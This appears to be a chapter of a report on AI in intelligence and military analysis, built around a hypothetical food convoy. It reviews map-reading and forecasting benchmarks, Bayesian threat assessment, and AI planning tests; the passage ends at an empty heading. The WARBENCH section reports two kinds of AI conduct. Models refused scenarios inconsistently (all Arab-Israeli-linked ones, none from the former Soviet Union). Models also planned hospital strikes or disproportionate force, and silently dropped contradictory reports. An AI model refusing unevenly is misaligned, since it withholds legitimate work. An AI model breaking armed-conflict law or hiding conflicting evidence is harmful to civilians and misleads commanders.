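Some of this work involves reading maps as pictures, because a scanned sheet or a villager's sketch may not come with a data file. *FRIEDA* (Pyo, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models with 500 questions about maps from public reports on subjects such as geology, disaster response and city planning. The questions took several steps to answer, and 298 of them needed more than one map. A typical question might require a model to find two areas using the legends of two maps, check whether they share a border, and read out a name. The models had to write their own answers rather than choose from a list.

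People averaged 85%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 38%, and GPT-5 scored 37%. The table lists the scores by spatial relation and gives an invented example of each relation for the valley.

| Relation | Example | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | In which direction is the ford from the village? | 92% | 72% | 69% |
| Within | Which bridges are inside the flood zone? | 88% | 35% | 28% |
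| Equal | Which field on the old map is the minefield on the new one? | 89% | 33% | 44% |
| Border | Which farms touch the minefield? | 89% | 32% | 25% |
| Intersect | Which roads cross the marsh? | 86% | 29% | 31% |
| Distance | How far is the ridge from the road? | 78% | 25% | 27% |

Even these scores reflect generous marking. A distance counted as correct if it was within 20% of the true figure, so 4.1 km would pass for 5 km. For orientation, the markers accepted the right compass point or either of its neighbours, so a random guess among eight directions would be accepted three times in eight.

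The choice of annotators and questions also raised the human score. The annotators were doctoral-level researchers, most with map expertise, and Pyo and colleagues normally kept a question only if at least two of three annotators gave the reference answer. That rule alone keeps the human average above about 67%. An untrained person would probably score below 85%, but for the convoy the relevant comparison is with trained analysts.

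On questions that all the annotators had answered correctly, about 26% of Gemini's errors came from misreading a legend and 24% from failing to line up one map with another. Adding irrelevant maps from the same document barely changed the models' scores, so finding the right map was not the main problem. An analyst in the valley constantly has to combine maps, for example to compare a soil map with a road map at a different scale.

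A model's accuracy also depends on the form of the question. *MAPVERSE* (Bhat, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) contains 11,837 human-written questions about 1,025 real maps. Gemini 2.5 answered 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but only 36% of those that asked for a single name or place and 38% of those that asked for a count. Without seeing the maps, it still got 63% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 4% of the single-answer questions and 5% of the counts. Asking whether the road crosses the marsh is therefore a weak test of whether a model has read the map, and it would be better to ask the model to name every road that crosses the marsh.

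When Bhat and colleagues reduced the resolution of the maps, the scores of a smaller model, Qwen 2.5, fell by up to half. An analyst who photographs a paper map with a phone should expect similar problems, at least with a model of that kind.

Newer models do considerably better. *OmniMapBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 2,096 questions about 1,603 maps, from building plans to transport networks. The models chose from listed answers or put items in order. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75%, up from 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model got 88% of the basic perception questions right but only 63% of those that needed several steps of reasoning. The main results include no human scores, so they do not show how far 75% is from human performance. Models tended to score lower on topographic maps and overhead images, the two kinds that the convoy's analyst uses most.

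Following a line is a more basic skill. *TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) tested it with pictures that each contained one winding line with coloured markers along it. Models had to list the markers in order. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the whole sequence right in 82% of the pictures, GPT-5.4 in 78%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 13%. Errors were concentrated where the line crossed itself. Roads on a map cross often, and a model that takes the wrong branch at a crossing may describe a route that doesn't exist.

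More reasoning helped only partly. On a set of harder pictures, GPT-5.4 Pro gave no answer for about 40% and was right on 95% of the rest. Petrova and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if the model keeps looking back at the picture. For the convoy, getting no answer is safer than getting the wrong road, provided the analyst has time to trace the route by hand.

Advising on what to do takes more than reading a map correctly. *PlanBench-V* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the ability to give such advice, with 1,629 questions about city and regional planning maps. The best 2026 model, Qwen3.6-Plus, outperformed the best 2025 model, GPT-4o, by 27%, but every model struggled to evaluate plans and make decisions. Only 29 questions covered those tasks, so the evidence for this weakness is limited.

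All five benchmarks appeared before GPT-6 Astra, whose 3D models showed a jump in spatial reasoning, so their scores may understate what systems available in late 2026 can do. The scores are more useful as a guide to which mistakes an analyst should check for first.

### Reading a picture or calling a tool

Mapping software could prevent many of these mistakes. A program can calculate the exact distance between the ridge and the road from their coordinates, while a model looking at a picture has to estimate it from the scale bar. A road network stored as data records which roads meet, so a route-finding program doesn't have to follow a line through a crossing. A model can also request a viewshed, which shows the ground visible to a lookout, instead of inferring the view from contour lines.

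The model might start by reading the assignment and requesting a viewshed from the hilltop. It uses the result to add a penalty to the exposed stretches of road, then uses the program to find the route with the lowest total penalty. Next, it changes the assumed weather and bridge strength to see whether the route changes. Finally, it compares the result with the latest photograph and prompts the analyst for any information that could still change the choice. The program does all the geometry, while the model selects the calculations and checks whether the results make sense.

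Tools do not prevent every error. If a model mistakes the symbol for marsh for the symbol for orchard, it will give the program the wrong value for how hard the ground is to cross, and the program will find the best route for the wrong terrain. The model can also enter the coordinates of the wrong hill, as in the earlier example of a miscopied map reference. It can catch some of these errors by examining the map independently. If the program reports a clear view of the hilltop but the map shows a high ridge in between, the model should check the coordinates and units before it passes on the result.

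A written description of the map is a poor substitute for the map. In an experiment for OmniMapBench, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe each map before it saw the question, then answer from the description alone. Even with up to 1,024 tokens for the description, its accuracy was 34% lower than when it could see the map. The same procedure lowered its accuracy by only 8% on a benchmark of scanned documents. In a team of agents, the planner should therefore be able to open the map, or at least send specific questions to the agent that has it.

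The picture-based benchmarks test only part of terrain analysis, because their questions already specify what to look for. A fuller test would give a system mapping software, a deadline and data files with deliberate faults, such as a missing soil layer or a bridge shown as collapsed in a newer photograph. Examiners would record which faults the system noticed, what it asked for and which route it recommended, then give trained analysts the same materials for comparison. A system with perfect map-reading scores could still fail this test if it never asked how much weight a bridge can bear.

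## Threat assessment, step by step

The analyst has to infer whether the armed group intends to block the road, because nobody can measure intent the way an engineer can measure how much weight a bridge will bear. The evidence is what the group owns, where it goes and what people say about it, and some of those people may be mistaken or lying.

### Where tracking ends and judgement begins

Data fusion means combining information from many sources into one picture. The standard description is the JDL model, named after the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US Department of Defense committee. *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, 2004) describes the model's levels, which the table applies to the valley.

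| Level | What it covers | Example in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Signals | Features in the raw data | A warm patch in a night-time image |
| 1: Objects | What and where each separate thing is | Three pickup trucks heading east |
| 2: Situation | How things are related, including who is working with whom and why | The trucks belong to the armed group and are travelling together |
| 3: Impact | The consequences for one's own side | They could close the road before the convoy passes |
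| 4: Process refinement | What to collect next | Send a drone to look for felled trees |

Tracking belongs to Level 1, where a second photograph can usually show whether there were three trucks. Judgement begins at Level 2 because, as Steinberg points out in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* (2006), most relationships cannot be observed directly, and analysts have to infer them from what people and things are like and what they do. For example, an analyst who knows the exact position of every truck still doesn't know whether one driver is giving the others orders.

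An assessment need not go through the levels in order. A single truck full of explosives might justify a warning before anyone knows who owns it. An assessment can also work downwards, using a relationship to infer an object that nobody has seen. In Steinberg's example, a fire-control radar suggests a missile battery, which in turn suggests launchers nearby. A fuel truck parked in a wood suggests that there are vehicles for it to refuel.

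### Who and what the reports describe

The analyst first has to identify the actors. "The armed group" might be two rival bands, or one band and some farmers who rent out their trucks. Even who is a friend and who is an enemy may be unclear, and Steinberg treats a source's allegiance as something to estimate, like a vehicle's position.

The next step is to decide which reports describe the same thing. Suppose a shepherd saw three trucks at the mill at 2 p.m., and a driver saw three at the quarry at 2.30. The track between them is 12 km long, so the same trucks would have had to average 24 km/h. If the track is too rough to drive faster than 15 km/h, either there are six trucks or someone has the time wrong. If the trucks could have managed 30 km/h, there may be only three. Treating two sets of trucks as one would halve the group's apparent strength, and counting the same trucks twice would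 double it.

The analyst can then consider what the group might do. Steinberg, drawing on earlier work by Little and Rogova, treats a threat as the product of capability, opportunity and intent. One way to put numbers on this is to multiply three probabilities, each of which takes the earlier ones as given:

$$P(\text{block}) = P(\text{capability}) \times P(\text{opportunity} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{intent} \mid \text{both})$$

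Suppose there is an 80% chance that the group has enough people and vehicles. If it does, there is a 50% chance, based on the terrain analysis, that it can reach a suitable stretch of road in time. If it can, there is a 25% chance that it wants to. Multiplying these gives a risk of 10%. If a flood then cuts the group's only track and lowers its chance of getting there in time to 10%, the risk falls to 2%, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about what the group wants.

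### Updating the estimate

With the risk at 10%, an observer reports that the group's vehicles are moving near the road. The analyst thinks there is a 60% chance of seeing such movement if the group is going to block the road and a 20% chance if it isn't. In 100 situations like this, the group would block the road in 10, and the observer would see movement in 6 of them. In the other 90, the observer would see movement 18 times. So 6 of the 24 sightings would come before a roadblock, or one in four. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation as a formula:

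$$P(\text{block} \mid \text{movement}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = 0.25$$

Odds are often easier to work with. The odds of a roadblock start at 1 to 9. Movement is three times as likely if the group is going to block the road as if it is not, so the sighting triples the odds, making them 1 to 3.

A villager then reports the same movement. If the villager saw it independently, the odds triple again to 1 to 1, a risk of 50%. But if the villager is repeating what the first observer said, the second report adds no evidence and the risk is still 25%, so counting it as independent would wrongly double the estimate.

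Analysts often don't know whether one report copies another. Suppose there is an even chance that the villager is repeating the first report. A copy would arrive whatever the group was planning, so the chance of getting the second report is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the group is going to block the road and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it isn't. The second report therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.6, which raises the risk to about 31%. Software can do this arithmetic instantly. It is harder to notice that both reports misspell the same village or give the same wrong number of trucks, because that takes attention and a good memory.

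### Comparing explanations

"The group will not block the road" covers several possibilities. Suppose that in a quarter of those cases the group is smuggling goods, which would produce visible movement half the time. In the rest, it is doing nothing unusual, and the chance of seeing movement is 10%. The weighted average is the 20% used above.

| Explanation | Probability before the sighting | Chance of seeing movement | Probability after the sighting |
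|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a roadblock | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| Smuggling | 22.5% | 50% | 47% |
| Nothing unusual | 67.5% | 10% | 28% |

Smuggling is now the leading explanation. An analyst who asked only whether the sighting was consistent with a roadblock would say yes and might never think of smuggling.

Intelligence services teach a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to prevent this mistake. Analysts list the possible explanations and look for evidence against each one, rather than evidence that supports their favourite (Marlin, 2018, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Minimize Information Overload and Cognitive Biases*). A rumour that "something is going on" fits every explanation, so it doesn't help analysts choose between them. Felled trees across the road would be much more useful, because smugglers need the road open and the trees would therefore be evidence against smuggling.

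Marlin, a US Army major, also discusses why people need such a method. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, argued that major intelligence failures usually come from poor analysis of the available information, not from a lack of it. Analysts tend to see what they expect and dismiss what doesn't fit. Experienced analysts may be more prone to this because their habits of thought have served them well before.

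### Consequences and the next question

Whether a 25% risk is too high depends on the consequences of each route. Suppose the soft ground is safe but slow, and running into a roadblock would be ten times as bad as the delay. The soft ground is then the better choice whenever the risk of a roadblock is above 10%, so the convoy should take it.

The analyst has time for one more check and can either send an independent observer to look for vehicles again or photograph the roadside. Photographs would show felled trees or other obstacles 80% of the time if the group is preparing a roadblock and 5% of the time if it isn't.

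| Check | Risk if it finds something | Risk if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Second look for vehicles | 50% | 14% |
| Photograph of the roadside | 84% | 7% |

The second look can't change the decision, because the risk stays above 10% whatever the observer finds. There is about a 76% chance that the photograph will show nothing, in which case the convoy could use the faster road. Choosing well takes arithmetic, planning and an awareness of what one doesn't know.

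### Deception, silence and rare events

The earlier figures assumed that the group behaved as if nobody were watching. Suppose instead that it knows about the observer. It hides its vehicles when it plans a roadblock, which lowers the chance of seeing movement to 10%, and drives them openly at other times, which raises that chance to 40%. A sighting should now lower the estimated risk of a roadblock from 10% to just under 3%. An analyst who still used the old figures would raise the estimate to 25% and send the convoy the slow way unnecessarily.

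If the group learned that the analyst had seen through the trick, it could go back to moving openly before an attack. An opponent who can guess the analyst's probabilities can exploit any fixed set of them. The analyst therefore has to work out what the group believes about the analyst's own beliefs, which is a demanding form of social cognition. Steinberg's formal notation can represent such chains of beliefs about other people's beliefs.

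Deception also makes it hard to rate sources. Engineers can test a sensor against a known object, but they can't test an enemy's propaganda or an informant with private motives this way. Steinberg proposes judging each source against everything else that is known. This works against careless sources but less well against patient ones, because an informant might supply nine true reports about trivial matters so that the analyst will believe the tenth.

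A lack of reports can be evidence, but only if somebody was looking. If an observer watched the road properly and saw no movement, the risk falls from 10% to about 5%. If fog hid the road all night, the risk stays at 10%. If there was an even chance that fog hid the road at the critical time, the risk falls to about 8%. The analyst therefore has to track which searches took place, including unreported ones that found nothing. A model that receives only the reports could easily treat an unwatched road as a quiet one, unless it detects the gap and requests the missing information.

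When attacks are rare, nearly all warnings are false alarms. If the group blocks the road for only one convoy in 100, the original sighting raises the risk from 1% to just 3%. The starting figure is also uncertain. If the last 20 convoys got through without trouble, the true risk could still be 14% per convoy, because at that risk a run of 20 safe journeys would happen about once in 20 times. Analysts therefore have to look for similar groups in other places and judge how similar they are, which takes general knowledge as well as reasoning.

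Intent is difficult to infer even without deception or rarity, because the same behaviour can have several purposes. The group might put trucks by the road to stop the convoy, to charge it a toll or to guard against a rival. It may think the food convoy is carrying weapons. It may not have decided yet, and its decision could depend on what the convoy does. Steinberg includes this in Level 3, where analysts estimate how their own side's planned actions will affect the opponent. Analysts need theory of mind to picture the convoy from the group's side, and flexible thinking to give up a first impression.

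### Forecasting contests between people and models

The best evidence on whether models can estimate the probabilities of events well comes from public contests. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a tournament in which AI systems ("bots") compete with professional human forecasters ("Pros"). Wilson (2026) analysed the spring tournament in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of these questions, and the organisers hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. The main comparison was between a team of the ten Pros and a team of ten of the best bots, chosen by their results on the other questions.

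On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave 60% to an event that took place and the Pros gave 50%, the bots would score 18. A score of zero means equal performance.

The bots averaged −20.03 against the Pros in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. The spring result's 95% confidence interval, −4.87 to 2.37, includes zero, so it doesn't show that the Pros were better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the summer tournament, a tiny gap compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935).

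Individually, the best people still beat every bot, with nine of the ten Pros doing so in spring and four in summer. Adding more bots did not improve the forecasts, as a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten. An analyst who averages every report on the valley, good and bad, could have a similar problem.

The spring results also varied by type of question. According to Metaculus, the bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and 3.47 on questions with a numerical answer. The samples were small, with only nine multiple-choice questions, so these differences may be due to chance.

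In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. Before it ended, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compared such results to exhibition matches because they are less strict than a direct test of people against machines. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, still thought AI was now close to human performance.

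De Neufville credits this mainly to the amount of research a model can do. In half an hour it can do work that would take de Neufville a week, so it can look up how often similar events have happened instead of guessing. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. An analyst could use the same ability to search years of local news for every earlier roadblock in the valley. De Neufville also says that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability, miss connections that other forecasters would make, or are too confident.

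Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an analyst gives many convoys a 30% risk of meeting a roadblock, about 30% of them should meet one. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose 10 out of 100 convoys meet a roadblock. An analyst who says 10% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which convoys should detour. Another analyst says 40% for 20 of the convoys, 8 of which meet a roadblock, and 2.5% for the other 80, 2 of which do. The second analyst is equally well calibrated and far more useful. The Metaculus score rewards both calibration and the ability to separate high-risk cases from low-risk ones, so a good average score doesn't show how far to trust a model's 90% forecasts.

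A second project, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the project, announced that the two had probably reached parity (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), questions what part of this benchmark measures. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters receive the current market price with the question. By August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price, and none, including the superforecasters' median, did convincingly better after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore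 require little more than staying close to the market price, and there is no prediction market on the convoy.

### What public questions leave out

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, an organisation that provides superforecasts to clients, objects that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, which limits what they show. That matters little for a convoy that leaves within two days. It also objects that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast when the market moves, even if the market is overreacting to the news. This objection is more relevant here, because the group in the valley could start the news itself.

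Most public forecasting questions don't involve an opponent who has studied a particular forecaster's habits and is trying to mislead that forecaster. Tesla, for example, doesn't change its deliveries to fool forecasting bots. Some questions about wars and elections do involve people who lie, but they are trying to mislead each other or the public.

A forecasting habit that works well in a tournament could help an opponent. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", which is sensible for most questions because most things change slowly. But a group planning to attack a convoy by surprise might let several earlier convoys pass so that the status quo looked safe.

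A conditional question, such as "Will the group block the road if the convoy goes that way?", is more useful to the commander than "Will the group block the road?" Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

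Even a correct conditional forecast may not reveal cause and effect. Suppose convoys have used the main road only when the group was busy elsewhere. The records would show very few roadblocks there, and "if the convoy takes the main road, it will probably be safe" would have been a good forecast. But it would be bad advice this week if the group is no longer busy elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study how well AI can distinguish conditional forecasts from cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what that decision caused, which is impossible with a real convoy.

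Forecasters also struggle with unprecedented events. Alexander says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress many times. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical questions, that year. An armed group that had just acquired its first drones could also surprise forecasters, because its past behaviour would be a poor guide.

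Finally, public contests use questions with answers that everyone can check, but if the convoy in the earlier example takes the soft ground, nobody may ever learn whether the group was waiting on the road. The convoy uses the road only when the estimated risk is 10% or less, so the staff will collect plenty of evidence about their low estimates and hardly any about their high ones. A model could overestimate every serious threat for years without anyone being able to prove it.

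### Language models in intelligence analysis

Research on intelligence work began with simpler tasks than judging a threat. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4 Turbo, what such models could do for armed forces, and also tried it on some tasks. Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well, and kept the essential points when they asked for different lengths and formats. But when they repeated a conversation on another day, some of its answers changed for no apparent reason.

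That was an informal trial of an old model, without scores or a comparison with analysts, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The inconsistency is still worth testing for, because if a model used the same reports to put the risk at 8% in the morning and 25% in the afternoon, the convoy's route would depend on when somebody asked.

*On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024) suggests combining language models with Bayesian reasoning and decision theory. In the valley, the model could read the reports and flag two that seem to share a source, while ordinary software updated the odds. This would prevent arithmetic mistakes and let the analyst inspect every assumption, but a wrong input would still give a wrong answer.

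Caballero and Jenkins would limit language models to supporting roles, but warn that even a summary could be disastrous if it contained an invented fact and a senior commander relied on it. They report that by 2024 thousands of US intelligence analysts already used Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises public material and answers questions about it. Its summaries include annotations, which can help an analyst trace a claim to its source. In the convoy example, an analyst could use them to discover that two reports of moving trucks came from the same shepherd.

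Marlin hoped in 2018 that machines might detect what analysts overlook, because machines lack the habits of thought that people grow up with. That argument is weaker for generative models, which learn from text written by people, including people with the mind-sets Heuer described. If a model was trained on the same histories an analyst has read, both may predict that the group will repeat its last ambush. Their agreement would then be much like the villager's report, and the analyst shouldn't count it as a second, independent opinion.

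## Military planning tests and present military use

Drivers given a well-supported estimate of a 25% chance of a roadblock still have to choose a route. In military planning, staff officers use findings about terrain and threats to develop courses of action, compare them and recommend one. The commander then decides. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose software for most of this work. Park is an officer in South Korea's defence ministry, and Kim works at the country's defence research agency.

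### From findings to a decision

The proposed system would follow the planning steps that armies already use:

1. A language model reads the order from headquarters and lists the tasks in it, including unstated ones. An order to deliver food across the valley, for example, implies finding a safe crossing.
2. Software combines the terrain, the enemy's likely positions and the available vehicles into several candidate plans.
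3. A simulated war game plays each plan against the enemy's most likely course of action.
4. The system compares the plans' chances of success, expected losses and reliability, then recommends one and explains why.

Separate models would process pictures, language and sensor readings, and software would merge the results into a map of the enemy's positions. A generative model would guess the positions of unseen units from the enemy's doctrine, such as a habit of putting command posts on high ground. The map would show observed units with solid lines and guessed ones with dashed lines, so a commander could tell them apart. This is a sensible safeguard, but the guesses depend on the enemy following a known doctrine, and the armed group in the valley may not have one.

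Testing the plans only against the most likely enemy move can also mislead. Suppose the convoy has 14 trucks, and the staff think there is a 70% chance that the group stays away, 25% that it blocks the road and 5% that it waits by the soft ground. The table shows how many trucks would arrive in time.

| Plan | Group stays away (70%) | Group blocks the road (25%) | Group waits by the soft ground (5%) | Weighted average |
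|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trucks by road | 14 | 4 | 14 | 11.5 |
| All trucks over the soft ground | 12 | 12 | 2 | 11.5 |
| Half each way | 13 | 8 | 8 | 11.5 |

Filling in this table is analysis. If only the group's most likely move mattered, the road would be the best choice. The averages are equal across all three moves, so a recommendation needs another reason. A system might recommend splitting the convoy, because at least eight trucks would then arrive whatever the group did.

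The commander might know that the town needs 12 truckloads for the week. The soft-ground plan delivers that many 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the road and 70% for the split. A system can work out the consequences of each goal, but the table doesn't show which goal is right. To decide, the commander has to settle what the plan must achieve and which risks the drivers should take, and then answer for the result.

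Park and colleagues want human commanders to keep the final authority, and they think a fully autonomous system is out of reach for now. They are more optimistic about the second step, and think current AI can already generate every possible plan if it has the data. But fourteen trucks with two routes give 16,384 ways to assign trucks to routes before anyone picks a departure time, so a commander needs a few plans that differ in important ways rather than all of them. The system is still a design, and Park and colleagues leave testing it in simulations to future work.

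### COA-GPT, an early experiment

Two US Army researchers, Goecks and Waytowich (2024), had already tested a simpler planner in *COA-GPT*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from military doctrine, a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of units. The mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The model wrote a plan within seconds, a person commented on it, and the model revised it. The researchers then ran each plan in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*.

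The best version's average score was 3.4% below that of a human expert who played the same battle with a mouse and keyboard. COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suspect this was because it gave each unit a single order at the start, while the human could react as the battle developed.

The scoring did little to discourage those losses. A plan gained 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed, so a one-for-one trade left the score unchanged. The human comments were also the same two instructions every time, and one of them told the model how to divide its forces, so the person who wrote them deserves part of the credit for the improved score. The enemy held fixed positions and made no attempt to deceive. The experiment showed in 2024 that a language model could write a plan that a simulator could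 run, but it is poor evidence of how well a current model would plan against a thinking opponent.

### WARBENCH

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. They removed the names of countries and places and reduced long wars to single engagements. Three of the models were commercial, three were large models with downloadable weights, and three were small enough to run on a laptop. Each model had to write its own plan instead of choosing from a list.

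The score for decision quality has four parts:

| Part | Points | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | 3 | Identifying every priority target |
| Resource allocation | 3 | Assigning the best mix of forces |
| Timing | 2 | Putting the actions in the right order at the right times |
| Force preservation | 2 | Protecting one's own side as well as possible |

Dividing the total by 10 gives a score from 0 to 1. A separate legal score measures how often a model obeyed the law of armed conflict in situations where the law limited its options. The next table gives decision quality by setting, with the number of scenarios in brackets, followed by the legal score and the share of scenarios each model refused to answer.

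| Model | Open or desert (18) | Mixed or coastal (32) | Mountain or forest (58) | City (28) | Legal compliance | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
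| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Every model did best in open country and worst in cities, where plans have to allow for civilians, protected buildings and short lines of sight. Scores also fell when one side was much stronger. Claude averaged 0.95 when the two sides were close in strength and 0.76 when one was more than three times as strong as the other.

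Models that identified the legal limits in a scenario were much more likely to comply with them. The small models sometimes authorised strikes on hospitals with no sign of having identified them as legally protected. The larger models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging how much civilian harm a military gain could justify. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of all violations, and attacks on protected sites accounted for 27%.

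Refusing to answer did not reliably indicate good legal judgement. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was just as severe. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude, yet still broke the law more often in the scenarios it answered.

The small models matter because a convoy can lose its connection to headquarters. Compressing them to run faster made them much worse. Llama 3.2 3B's legal compliance fell from 31% to 7.5% when Li and colleagues stored its weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. Even when compressed, the small models met a five-second time limit in fewer than 15% of scenarios. Asking models to reason before answering slightly helped the five that could do so, raising decision quality by an average of 0.02 and legal compliance by 3.8 percentage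 points.

A plan can read well and still fail, as in one published answer from DeepSeek-V3.2 to a scenario based on fighting in Chad's capital. In the scenario, rebels in a tall building have cut a supply road, and a crowded maternity hospital stands behind them. The answer mentioned that a dust storm had grounded friendly helicopters, but the plan still included tricking the rebels into thinking the helicopters were about to attack, although the rebels could see the storm too. The plan also included a commitment to spare the hospital, but it called for snipers to aim at fuel cans on vehicles that, according to Li and colleagues, stood in the courtyard next to the hospital. The answer discusses the law at length, and a commander with ten minutes could easily miss both problems.

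### Missing and contradictory reports

Li and colleagues also repeated the test with a share of the sentences deleted from each scenario. In another version, they replaced a share of the facts with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible. The table gives Claude Opus 4.6's published scores, starting with its overall average.

| Information | Decision quality |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 |
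| 20% missing | 0.82 |
| 40% missing | 0.74 |
| 60% missing | 0.52 |
| 40% contradictory | 0.48 |

False information hurt performance more than missing information did. Removing 40% of the sentences lowered Claude's score by 0.10, while conflicting reports at the same rate lowered it by 0.36. Models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other. In the valley, for example, a model might get one report that the bridge is sound and another that it has collapsed, and plan the crossing without mentioning the second. When a lot of information was missing, models often relied on whatever numbers were left, such as a troop count, instead of becoming more cautious or asking for clarification.

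The lower scores could reflect either bad reasoning or missing facts. Even a perfect planner would score lower, because nobody can identify every priority target after someone deletes the sentence that mentions one. The scoring also gives no points for asking a question, which may be the best response to an incomplete report. The written descriptions of what models did are therefore more useful here than the scores, because they identify a habit that an analyst can check for by giving a model two contradictory reports.

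### How far to trust the scores

The three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were language models whose own plans were also being judged. Each plan's quality score is the average of their three marks. If Claude gave its own plans 0.09 more than they deserved, its average would rise by 0.03, which equals its lead over GPT-5.4 Pro in open country. The order of the top models is therefore uncertain. But a single biased judge could not explain the gap between the large and small models, because that gap is at least 0.40 in every setting and one judge can move an average by at most a third of a point.

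Li and colleagues checked the judges against human experts on 27 scenarios. The three judges' yes-or-no legal verdicts matched the experts' verdicts 85% to 93% of the time with a checklist written by specialists in military law, and 67% to 78% of the time without it. This supports the legal scores more than the tactical ones, since a judge can be good at spotting an unlawful order but poor at recognising a bad plan.

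Claude's drop from 0.94 in open country to 0.80 in cities should also be interpreted cautiously. Only 18 scenarios took place in open country, and Li and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between scenarios. All nine models showed the same pattern, but this is weak confirmation because they all answered the same 18 scenarios. If those happened to be easy, every model would have scored higher in open country.

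The effect of setting is also hard to separate from that of the type of war. Claude scored 0.93 in wars between states, 0.84 in civil wars, 0.81 against insurgencies and 0.75 in "hybrid" conflicts, which fall between war and peace. There were 19 wars between states, about as many as open-country scenarios. If the two groups largely overlap, a model might do well in deserts because regular armies, which are easier to predict, fight there. Li and colleagues give no table that combines setting with type of conflict, so the cause remains unclear.

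Other features of the study affect what a high score means:

- The legal scores cover only the scenarios a model answered. GPT-5.4 Pro answered 111 and Qwen3.5-397B answered 132, so they didn't sit quite the same exam.
- The scenarios are real history. Li and colleagues discarded those that models seemed to remember, but their more sensitive check works only on models with downloadable weights, so a commercial model may still have recognised some battles.
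- A plan that ignores its own side's survival loses only two points, and could still score 0.80, the same as Claude's average in cities. This is the problem of compensability again, and a convoy commander would reject such a plan outright.
- No human planners took the test. A score of 0.80 might be better or worse than a trained officer's.

The tests took place in January and February 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and other newer models, so the scores also don't show what the best systems can do now. WARBENCH is most useful for its warnings about small models, contradictory reports and plans that mention the law without following it.

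### Escalation in simulated crises

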